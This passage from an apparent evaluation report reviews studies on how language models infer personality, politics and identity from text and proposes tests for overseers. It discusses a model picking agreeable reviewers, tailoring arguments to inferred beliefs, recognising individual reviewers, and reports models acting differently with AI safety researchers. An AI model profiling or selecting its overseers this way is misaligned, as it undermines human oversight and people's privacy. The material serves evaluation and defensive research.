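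Correlations also don't show whether scores are uniformly too high or too low. GPT-4's scores were too low on every trait, by about 0.4 points for openness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism, on a scale that spans only four points. Lowering everyone's score by the same amount changes neither the ranking nor r. Anyone who wants to use the scores themselves, for example to flag every reviewer above 4 on agreeableness, would have to recalibrate them first.

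Peters and colleagues found few signs that the inferences worked better for some groups than for others. They made 25 comparisons between pairs of groups (such as men and women, or richer and poorer users) and found two significant differences in the correlations. With that many comparisons, one or two would turn up by chance.

### What a correlation of 0.44 allows

The formula used earlier for the Facebook study, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, also gives the chance that a model correctly identifies the more extraverted of two randomly chosen people. The table shows this chance for each of the three conditions, along with the share of variation that the model's ratings explain and the information they provide, which is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits.

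| | r | Pairs in the right order | Variation explained | Bits per trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 0.443 | 65% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Acquaintance | 0.218 | 57% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Assistant | 0.117 | 54% | 1% | 0.01 |

Random guessing would get half the pairs right, so 65% is a modest improvement. A correlation of r = 0.44 is weak for predicting one person's score. Guessing that everyone was average would give a typical error of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are, and using the model's ratings would reduce it to about 0.9 standard deviations. All five traits together would provide about 0.8 bits of information.

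The same correlation, though weak, is more useful to a system that can choose which reviewer to send its work to than to one with a fixed overseer. If a model picked the ten people it rated most agreeable from a company's 100 reviewers, on average about eight would be above the median for agreeableness and about three would be among the ten most agreeable. Picking ten at random would give averages of five and one.

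Measurement error in the BFI-2 explains little of this. Correcting for a reliability of 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the correlation from 0.44 to only between 0.47 and 0.50. People aren't much more accurate. In the Facebook study by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, friends' ratings correlated with people's own at 0.49, though the friends presumably had more to go on than 15 messages.

### Conversations that set out to measure personality

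Peters and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with very simple prompts, and called their results a lower bound. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) later got similar numbers with a newer model and a longer conversation. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, they had 33 people each hold 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each chat started from one of 20 prepared questions, four for each trait, and ended when the model judged that it had enough information or after ten messages from the user. Another model then read all 20 transcripts and scored the person.

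The correlations with a 50-item questionnaire were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. Their mean is 0.46, close to the 0.44 that GPT-4 reached in 15 rounds. But a sample of 33 people is too small to tell whether the newer set-up is better. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and from 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness.

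Some of the prepared questions are much like questionnaire items. One asks whether you would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The answer unsurprisingly agrees with what people later tick beside statements about sociability. Everybody also did the chats before the questionnaire, so some may have ticked answers to match what they had just told the chatbot.

Matšenas and colleagues compared the two methods' average scores for 33 people and found no significant difference in conscientiousness, openness or neuroticism. This doesn't establish that the methods are statistically equivalent for these traits, as they describe them, because a sample this small can easily miss a real difference. The methods could also produce the same average while giving each person different scores.

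*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, is the main comparison for a much longer conversation. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and views. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer a Big Five questionnaire as that person would. The model's results had a correlation of 0.78 with the participants' own, or 0.80 after adjusting for each person's consistency. The 0.95 that Matšenas and colleagues cite from this study is the correlation between the participants' own results when they took the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart.

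Even 0.78 isn't comparable with the 0.44 from Peters and colleagues, because Park and colleagues calculated a correlation within each person's set of scores and then averaged over people. Most people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a model can do quite well on this measure just by knowing how people typically answer. That knowledge doesn't help when the correlation is calculated across people, as it is in the other studies. Two hours of interview probably do reveal more than 15 messages, but these two figures can't show how much more.

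### Text that nobody steered towards personality

An overseer's messages are rarely answers to questions about personality. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used text partway between the two: 555 interviews from earlier studies of stress, with firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, first-year students and others. Interviewers asked about the previous day, coping, and good and bad experiences. These questions weren't designed to bring out the Big Five, but people talked about themselves at length, averaging about 3,000 words. The analysis covered the 518 people with complete BFI-10 scores.

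Four models read the transcripts and rated each person. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 mini on conscientiousness, and some correlations were negative. The models did best on "tends to be lazy" out of the ten individual statements, with a correlation of 0.27. Every model's correlation was negative for "is outgoing, sociable".

The models gave nearly the same ratings when the researchers repeated the test, so randomness doesn't explain their errors. One transcript suggests a possible cause. A participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends, and a model rated their extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, although their own score was 2.0. The model had taken a busy week as a sign of a sociable personality. Zhu and colleagues describe this as confusing temporary states with lasting traits.

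The researchers in this study sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, and counted how often the model landed in the right band or the one beside it. This measure makes the model look more accurate than it is. Every band is either moderate or next to moderate, so a model can reach 100% by answering "moderate" for everyone. Most of the rates were above 70%, and Llama 3.3 reached 100% on three traits, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, never rose above 0.11.

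The way Zhu and colleagues prepared the transcripts may have made the task harder. They removed punctuation and common words with a standard tool whose list includes "I", "we" and "not", so "I'm not a worrier" and "I'm a worrier" would look much alike. But this can't be the whole explanation. In a 2026 follow-up, they gave GPT-5 mini the same interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions included, and the correlations were still low, from −0.09 to 0.16.

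That follow-up also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, here transcripts paired with questionnaire scores. The results were much better for some traits. On people who were not in its training data, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness and 0.42 for neuroticism. It did worse than chance on openness. Two identical training runs gave 0.39 and 0.17 for extraversion.

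These are among the highest correlations in the field, and there is a reason to be wary of them. The 518 people came from five separate studies, and the interview questions differed between them. A model can easily tell that someone who describes a house fire and a heroin overdose is a firefighter. If the firefighters scored much higher or lower than the patients on conscientiousness, the model could get a high correlation by recognising the group, without learning anything about the individual. (This is the same trap as guessing that all programmers are young men.)

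Two details fit that explanation. The average scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were 2.74 and 2.63, below the midpoint of the scale, whereas people usually rate themselves well above it on both. Some groups may have scored very differently from the rest, so it would be worth checking the scoring for each group before using the dataset. The second detail is that a simpler predictor's correlation for conscientiousness rose from 0.48 to 0.58 when Zhu and colleagues trained it on 82 people instead of 414. A predictor should need far fewer examples to distinguish five kinds of interview than to learn subtle habits of speech. The researchers suggest that the result could also be due to their not having tuned the predictor's settings. Calculating the correlation separately within each group would show whether the first explanation is right.

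Real chatbot histories are closer still to an overseer's messages. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, about 93 each, for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels on each trait, rather than asking a chatbot to judge them.

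In the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports a top accuracy of 61%. The model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and poorly on conscientiousness, and its accuracy rose with longer chat histories. The 61% would be a strong result if users were split evenly among the three levels, but a poor one if 55% of them were in the middle level.

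Accuracy depended on the topic of conversation. When people talked to ChatGPT about relationships or reflected on their own lives, the model's accuracy on extraversion was 44% better than the baseline in relative terms, so a baseline of 33% would become about 48%. Cögendez and colleagues found better-than-random accuracy in "multiple cases", which implies that accuracy was no better than random in others. Asking how to make up with a friend reveals something about a person's social life, but overseers send a lot more messages like those asking why a script won't compile, which mostly don't reveal anything about it.

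### Why the results differ

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave ChatGPT the last 200 Facebook updates of each of 1,000 people who had taken a 100-item questionnaire. The average correlation between ChatGPT's estimates and the questionnaire scores was about 0.3. The table compares this result with those of the other studies that report correlations across people and used models without fine-tuning.

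| Study | People | What the model read | Questionnaire items | r for each trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues, assessment | About 190 | 15 rounds | 60 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Peters and colleagues, assistant | About 190 | 15 rounds | 60 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 33 | 20 guided chats | 50 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Peters and Matz | 1,000 | 200 Facebook updates | 100 | About 0.3 on average |
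| Marengo and colleagues | 1,214 | Two years of Facebook activity | 10 | 0.13 to 0.23, uncorrected |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 518 | Interviews of about 3,000 words | 10 | −0.09 to 0.16 |

The chatbot's questions probably matter most. Only Peters and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions while keeping everything else the same, and this raised the average correlation from 0.12 to 0.44. In a comparison between studies, 15 rounds of directed questions also did better than 200 Facebook updates, even though the updates come to about 3,400 words, more than most people would type in 15 messages.

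More text helps up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the first 100 words of each interview, the correlations for most traits were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, they reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and the full interviews did no better. These results don't show what would happen after 50 or 500 rounds with an overseer, which has to be estimated separately.

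Short questionnaires explain some of the low correlations but not the largest gap. Dividing the best result from prompting GPT-5 mini, 0.16 for conscientiousness, by the ceiling of 0.83 gives a corrected correlation of 0.19, still far below 0.44. With 518 people, the margin on a correlation near zero is only about 0.09 either way, so sample size doesn't explain the low results. The high figure, from 33 people, could easily have come out differently.

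The choice of model is harder to judge. On the interviews, GPT-5 mini did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini, but both are small, cheap models, and the full-sized versions might do better. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports that models given only a prompt agreed least with questionnaires, and that agreement rose as researchers customised the models to the task.

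Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) got strong results without customising the models in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Seven commercial models scored people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their scores agreed with the questionnaires about as well as ratings by people who knew the participants, or better, and the average of all seven did best. Participants could talk about whatever was on their minds, whereas many of the people in the interviews were describing an injury or a fire. The diaries also covered several days, so one unusually sociable afternoon had less effect on the scores.

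A fair test of current models would repeat the three conditions of Peters and colleagues with a full-sized model, a long questionnaire and several hundred people per condition. To apply to overseers, it would also need people doing real review work in the assistant condition, where the estimate is weakest. With 94 people in a group, a true correlation of 0.12 is hard to tell from zero, and doing so reliably takes more than 500.

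## Testing what a model infers about beliefs, and what it infers unasked

Political party is a convenient belief to test because many people openly say which party they support, and in the United States most of them name one of two. Testers can take people whose party they know, exclude those people's political writing, and ask a model to infer the party from the rest. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with two groups in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*.

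The first group was 3,511 members of Debate.org who listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats. The second was 1,992 Reddit users who hadn't stated a party. The researchers assigned each one a party based on which of two partisan forums, r/Conservative or r/democrats, was the one where their comments had received more upvotes than downvotes. They then collected up to 100 of each user's recent comments from the rest of Reddit. Each group was split almost equally between the two parties.

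GPT-4o read one text at a time, with each text containing everything a person had argued in one debate or written in one Reddit forum. For each text, it named a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then took a majority vote among each person's highest-confidence texts to get a single answer. The table gives F1 scores for texts outside the "Politics" category, averaged over the two parties, so random guessing gets about 0.5.

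| | One text | About a fifth of a person's texts | All of a person's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.649 | 0.685 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.689 | 0.799 |

(The middle column comes from a separate analysis that scored the data in five parts, each of which seems to have held about a fifth of everyone's texts.)

One text gave the model very little information. With two groups of equal size, 61% accuracy corresponds to about 0.03 bits, and 80% accuracy to 0.28 bits. Reaching 80% on Reddit took nearly 100 comments per person, spread over about 23 forums. An overseer who discusses one project with an AI system would provide much less variety.

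Some people are also much easier to read than others, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o scored about 0.5 on the texts where it was least confident and above 0.8 where it was most confident. A system that acted only on its confident guesses would be right much more often than the average suggests.

Texts outside the Politics category can still be political. On Debate.org, texts about religion gave a score of 0.742 per person, almost the same as the 0.750 for politics. Science gave 0.698 and health 0.687, and the most telling words in those texts included "climate" and "abortion". Sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to remove the remaining political texts. After this, GPT-4o still scored 0.670 per person on Debate.org. Some politics probably got past the classifier, but overt politics doesn't seem to explain most of the result.

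The choice of people matters more, because everyone in the study had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum. Their politics are probably easier to infer than those of a colleague who votes but rarely talks about it. The study included no independents.

Messages to a chatbot are closer to what an overseer would read. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. Two models then read each student's history and described the student's political views in up to 100 words. The students rated GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The models declined to guess much more often about politics than about personality.

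There is no base rate to compare these percentages with. Seventeen of the 38 students called themselves liberal or very liberal, and a mild description of someone who leans progressive and likes evidence might have satisfied most of them. If the researchers had also shown each student a description written for somebody else, the difference in ratings would have measured what the model learned about that student.

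### Telling a belief from a stereotype

A model can guess someone's party correctly without picking up anything about their politics. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers in cities, 70 of them Democrats, and 100 in the countryside, 70 of them Republicans. A model that can tell only where people live and guesses their party from that will be right 70% of the time, compared with a base rate of 50%.

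The trick shows up when you score each group separately. The model labels every city reviewer a Democrat, so it is right about 70% of them, the base rate for that group, and wrong about all 30 city Republicans. A model that infers the beliefs themselves would beat 70% within each group. Lee and colleagues don't report scores within groups, so their results could come from inferring the group, inferring the beliefs, or both.

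The difference matters a lot for oversight, but hardly at all for advertising. A system that relies on a stereotype will infer the same beliefs for every member of a team with similar backgrounds, so it can't use the stereotype to choose which of them to approach with which argument.

Testers can also write conversations in which a stereotype conflicts with the facts about the user. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates, covering age, gender, race and economic status. A simulated user introduces themselves and then spends six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Only some users state their group at the start. The topics are either neutral or stereotyped, and in the most useful version they clash with what the user has said, as when a user says he is a man and then asks about designing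 clothes.

The researchers checked three small open models after the user's introduction and again after one, three and six rounds. The models mostly retained what users had stated when the topics were neutral. When users stated nothing, stereotyped topics alone led the models to assume the user belonged to a particular group, especially for gender and race. For some groups, the models did so even when the user had stated a different group, and all three made assumptions about gender that contradicted the introduction.

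The same design would work for beliefs. One set of conversations would keep the person's stated opinion fixed and vary their hobbies, job and home town, and another would keep the background fixed and vary the opinion. If the model's guess changes with the background but not with the stated opinion, it is a stereotype. With real people, testers can get a similar comparison by pairing colleagues of the same age, sex, job and region who disagree.

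### Reading a guess that nobody asked for

In most of these tests, researchers ask the model for its guess. A model may also form one without being asked, and researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. Most later work builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), which used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat.

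The researchers first needed conversations in which the user's traits were known, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 of them, telling the models, for example, to make sure the conversation reflected that the user was male. They then gave each conversation to Llama 2 Chat, added the words "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at the last word, which are 5,120 numbers per layer.

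A probe gives each of the numbers a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀))

The x's are the activations and the w's are the probe's weights. Training adjusts these weights until p is high for male users and low for the others. The language model doesn't change. The researchers then tested the probe on the 20% of conversations they had kept out of training.

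The added sentence is a kind of question, so this first type of probe doesn't quite show what the model infers unasked. Chen and colleagues also trained a second type of probe at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added, and it did almost as well.

| Attribute | Options | Always naming the commonest | Probe after the added sentence | Probe with nothing added | Classifier that sees only the words |
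|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 3 | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Economic status | 3 | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The last column greatly weakens the evidence from the two before it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model, and it matched the probes. The invented users were told to show their attribute, so the text reveals it, and a probe could reach these scores by picking up vocabulary that any record of the text would contain.

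Garg also trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's. Its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for economic status, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes such characters. Garg concludes that the probe scores don't establish or rule out that Llama 2 has a user model.

Chen and colleagues tested their probes on real people. Nineteen volunteers asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan while a dashboard displayed its guesses about them. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. People cite this figure as evidence of how quickly a chatbot can infer a user's traits.

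The dashboard's accuracy was below the base rate. All 19 volunteers had a degree, so "college and beyond" was correct for everyone. At least 17 of them, and probably all, were aged 18 to 64, and 11 were women. Always answering "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time. The dashboard started every conversation at "unknown", so the rise in accuracy over six turns may show little more than the probes settling on an answer that fit all the volunteers. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right for 70.4% of the men's attributes and 58.6% of the women's.

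### Later probes and real conversations

Real conversations rarely come with facts about the user that a probe could be trained to predict. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user of each conversation and trained the probe to predict the model's answers. The probe therefore measures what the model would say about the user, which may be wrong.

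They used about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts, three newer open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3), and 13 attributes. The attributes included political orientation, trust in AI and tolerance of its errors. The last two are the closest to what might be useful for a system to know about an overseer.

For comparison, they trained other probes on prompts in which the user states the attribute or mentions something stereotypical, similar to the introductions Neplenbroek and colleagues had used. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the real conversations, where probes trained on real conversations scored at least 0.70. A probe that works almost perfectly on prompts like "Hello, I am a 16-year-old" may therefore be unreliable for measuring what a model infers during a long conversation.

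Holmov and colleagues also compressed the information about each user into 128 numbers, which were very similar across users. Their average corresponded to a male, European, middle-income, apolitical user with good intentions, although the models were highly confident only about the intentions. A probe result of "apolitical" may therefore reflect this default rather than anything the model inferred from the conversation.

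In all three models, the direction from sceptical of AI to trusting was almost the same as the directions from hostile to friendly and from adversarial to benign. The models might therefore represent a demanding reviewer in much the same way as an attacker, which would matter for oversight. However, more than half of the training texts were adversarial prompts, and the contrast between those and ordinary chats could be enough to align the directions. A collection of messages from polite sceptics would help to settle which explanation is right.

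Researchers can also alter the model's internal value and see how its answers change. Chen and colleagues pushed Llama 2's activations towards one value or its opposite while it answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 then matched the answers in each pair to the two values, and was right for 93% to 100% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights, but it said there were no direct flights when the user's economic status was set to low.

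This is stronger evidence than the probe scores, because counting words in a conversation can't change what the model writes next. It shows that the activations can affect the answers, but not how often an ordinary conversation changes the activations that much. The changes also aren't very precise. When Holmov and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 towards a new value for one attribute, its answer about that attribute changed 78% of the time, but its answers about the other twelve changed 37% of the time on average.

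A probe can find only the attributes someone thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this limit by training one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activations the description must contain. For Claude models, these descriptions mention traits such as the user's gender or occupation when they can be inferred from the text.

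The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The descriptions can contain invented details, so evaluators should confirm any claim by another method. A claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true.

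### Answers that change with the user

Evaluators often can't see a model's activations, so they have to judge what it has inferred about a user from its answers. Sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, seem like good evidence that the model has inferred what they want to hear. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. They measured how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, when the model also received earlier text.

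| Model | Share with no earlier text | Unrelated invented chats | The student's own chats | A profile made from those chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

The unrelated chats contained nothing about the student, yet they had about the same effect on GPT-4.1 mini as the student's real history, and three-quarters of the effect on Gemini. This is a reason to doubt that the models were flattering a person they had come to know. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish with many of the histories, and the researchers had to leave those out.

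The profiles had the largest effect on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 (33 points), but they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and that instruction may have made the models agreeable. How accurately a model had described the student's personality made no significant difference. Neither the students' chats nor the profiles significantly changed the newer GPT-5.1.

In a second test, on political views, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how close each explanation came to their own views. The history made no significant difference on average. But a model's explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher among students who said it had described their politics very accurately than among students whose politics it had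 declined to guess.

Jain and colleagues take this to mean that models mirror people's views when they can infer them. But the result could also arise without any mirroring, because their regression doesn't adjust for how the same students rated the explanations written without their history. A student who rates generously, or whose politics match the model's usual slant, would rate both the description and the explanations highly. Comparing each student's ratings of the explanations written with and without their history would remove that problem.

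A model's inference about a user can change its answers even when the inference is wrong. One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had taken him for a woman. A model can also infer something correctly without changing its answers, because the inference has no bearing on the task. A change in answers therefore shows that the model is using some inference about the user, but checking whether that inference is accurate requires comparing it with the person.

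*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence about people who resemble overseers. The researchers gave Claude 280 different user identities through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on tasks where the user's identity should not have mattered. A quarter of the identities were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. Claude chose what it would do in a dilemma, then said how confident it was that it would act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users, and 5.0 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character.

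The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of the models, significantly so in 16. In the full set of identities, invented people with the same employers as the AI figures produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains only part of the effect. The researchers gave the models these identities, so the models did not have to infer them. The effects are mostly small and not obviously harmful, but they show that a model can behave differently with the people who study its safety.

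### What to check when nobody asks for a profile

An evaluator should start with the information the software gives the model. Claude Code can put the email address of the user's account into the model's context, and that address may reveal a name and an employer before the overseer types anything. Many chatbots also store facts about the user from earlier conversations.

Such memories contain many mistakes. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had Llama 3.3 extract lasting facts about users from conversations and had human readers check them. The share of doubtful facts was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for invented ones. Over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as deciding from one translation request that someone is learning French. Another 16% confused the task with the person, such as when the model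 mistook the work experience in a made-up cover letter for the user's own. This second kind of mistake is likely to be common with overseers, who spend much of their time pasting in other people's work.

Those readers judged the facts from the conversations alone. In a test with overseers, they can check the entries themselves. Mixing in unlabeled entries from a colleague's memory would help. If overseers accept nearly as many of the colleague's entries as their own, the memory describes the team rather than the individual.

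To test whether the model uses the information it has gathered about a person, the evaluator can have it present the same work to that person four times: with the person's history, with a colleague's history, with unrelated text of the same length, and with no added text. Only a difference between the first two can come from information specific to that person. The evaluator can measure behaviors that oversight depends on, such as how often the model mentions a failed test, how confidently it describes its work, and whether it asks for approval.

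These differences may be small, so the test needs many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d in a share p, you need roughly 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² answers in each condition. If a model mentions a failed test half the time, detecting a drop of five percentage points takes about 1,600 answers per condition. These need to come from more than one task, because a result from a single task might apply only to that task.

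Reading the model's reasoning is no substitute for testing its behaviour. In Zhong and colleagues' main experiment, a second model checked summaries of Claude's reasoning from 14,066 trials and found that 0.84% mentioned recognising the user. Across model families, such mentions have mostly become rarer in newer versions, but the changes in behaviour have remained.

If the evaluator has access to the model's activations, it is worth training a probe on real review conversations. Some overseers should be kept out of the training data entirely, because otherwise the probe may learn to recognise individual people and look up their traits. A classifier given only the text should be trained and tested on the same conversations, split the same way. The probe's score is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the classifier's.

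## Testing whether a model recognises the individual writer

A writer's identity is more useful to a model than any single trait, because the model can use whatever its training data contained about that person. For example, a model that recognises its overseer as a particular researcher, rather than just as an agreeable Australian, may be able to infer without any further rounds what they think about AI safety or which kinds of error they complain about, based on their papers, blog posts and old forum arguments. A name is much less useful if the training data contained nothing about that person.

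### One text and no list of suspects

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and told them to name its author, even if unsure, and to give their evidence and a confidence level. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare it with, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

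A model could pass such a test by remembering the text itself, so the study used 18,677 texts that were either private or new. Most were reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors, had helped run the conference's programme and had ethics approval to study the reviews, and he did that part of the work alone. Four of his co-authors and two PhD students contributed private reviews of their own. The new texts all appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

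The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. For Reddit comments, the model had to give the exact username.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
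| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| New research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| New stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| New published reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The average ICML reviewer wrote between four and five of the 15,136 reviews, so always naming the same typical reviewer would give a baseline accuracy of about 0.03%.

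Fable 5.2 scored low on published reviews because it rarely identified the writers of those that seemed AI-written. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, labelled about half of the reviews as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the rest.

The ICML result is the most relevant to oversight. A peer reviewer reads someone else's technical work, looks for faults and writes a verdict, which is close to an overseer's job. But the models could have learned from everything these reviewers published in the six years after the conference, an advantage they wouldn't have with a newcomer.

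The risk is greater than the averages suggest because Fable 5.2's stated confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On the new texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only about 7% of the rest were right. A system that acted only on the more confident answers would seldom mistake one person for another. DeepSeek's stated confidence was useless for this purpose: it averaged 43%, but only 5% of its answers were right.

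### Who gets recognised

Fable 5.2's average of 31% on Reddit hides enormous differences between people. Desai and colleagues counted how often each user had posted in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026:

| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
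| 201 to 500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The 69% therefore applies to people who posted in one forum more than once a day. The 2% is one correct answer out of 47, for people who hadn't posted there that year. For those who had posted occasionally, the largest group, Fable 5.2 named the writer correctly about 13% of the time. These rates are per comment. Counted per person, 26% of the 860 users were correctly named at least once.

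Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may favour programming forums when they choose training data. If so, overseers who are programmers are easier to recognise than most people.

Nobody outside the companies that train the models can check how much of a person's writing a model was trained on. So the researchers gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They did this twice, in separate calls, and averaged the ratings.

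These ratings predicted recognition well. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5 correctly identified who wrote 44% of comments by users it rated at least 1.5, compared with 4% for other users. When an account that Opus 5.5 had identified was paired with one it hadn't, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time, but more posts only 78% of the time.

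For the ICML reviewers, academic prominence was a poor guide. The number of papers a reviewer had published correlated at 0.13 with Fable 5.2's accuracy on their reviews, and their citations at 0.11. The best outside measure was how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of training text, and even that reached only 0.31. An overseer can't easily judge their own exposure from their CV, but an evaluator can ask the model to rate the names of everyone on the team. (A common name may get a high rating because the model knows somebody else who has it.)

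Some of the link between familiarity and recognition is unavoidable, because a model can't name a person whose name it never learned. Well-known writers may also write more distinctively, so the link doesn't prove that seeing more of someone's writing causes recognition. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models with and without a particular person's writing.

Longer reasoning helps most when the writer is a little familiar to the model. The researchers varied how much reasoning the models did before answering questions about 442 Reddit comments. For very familiar accounts, Fable 5.2 was right about 90% of the time at every setting. For the 19 accounts it rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts, it rose from zero to only 8%. An evaluator who tests at a low setting to save money could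 therefore considerably underestimate the model's ability.

These settings also make models harder to compare. Fable 5.2 named almost twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older, but some of the gap may come from running Fable 5.2 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium.

### How a model can recognise someone

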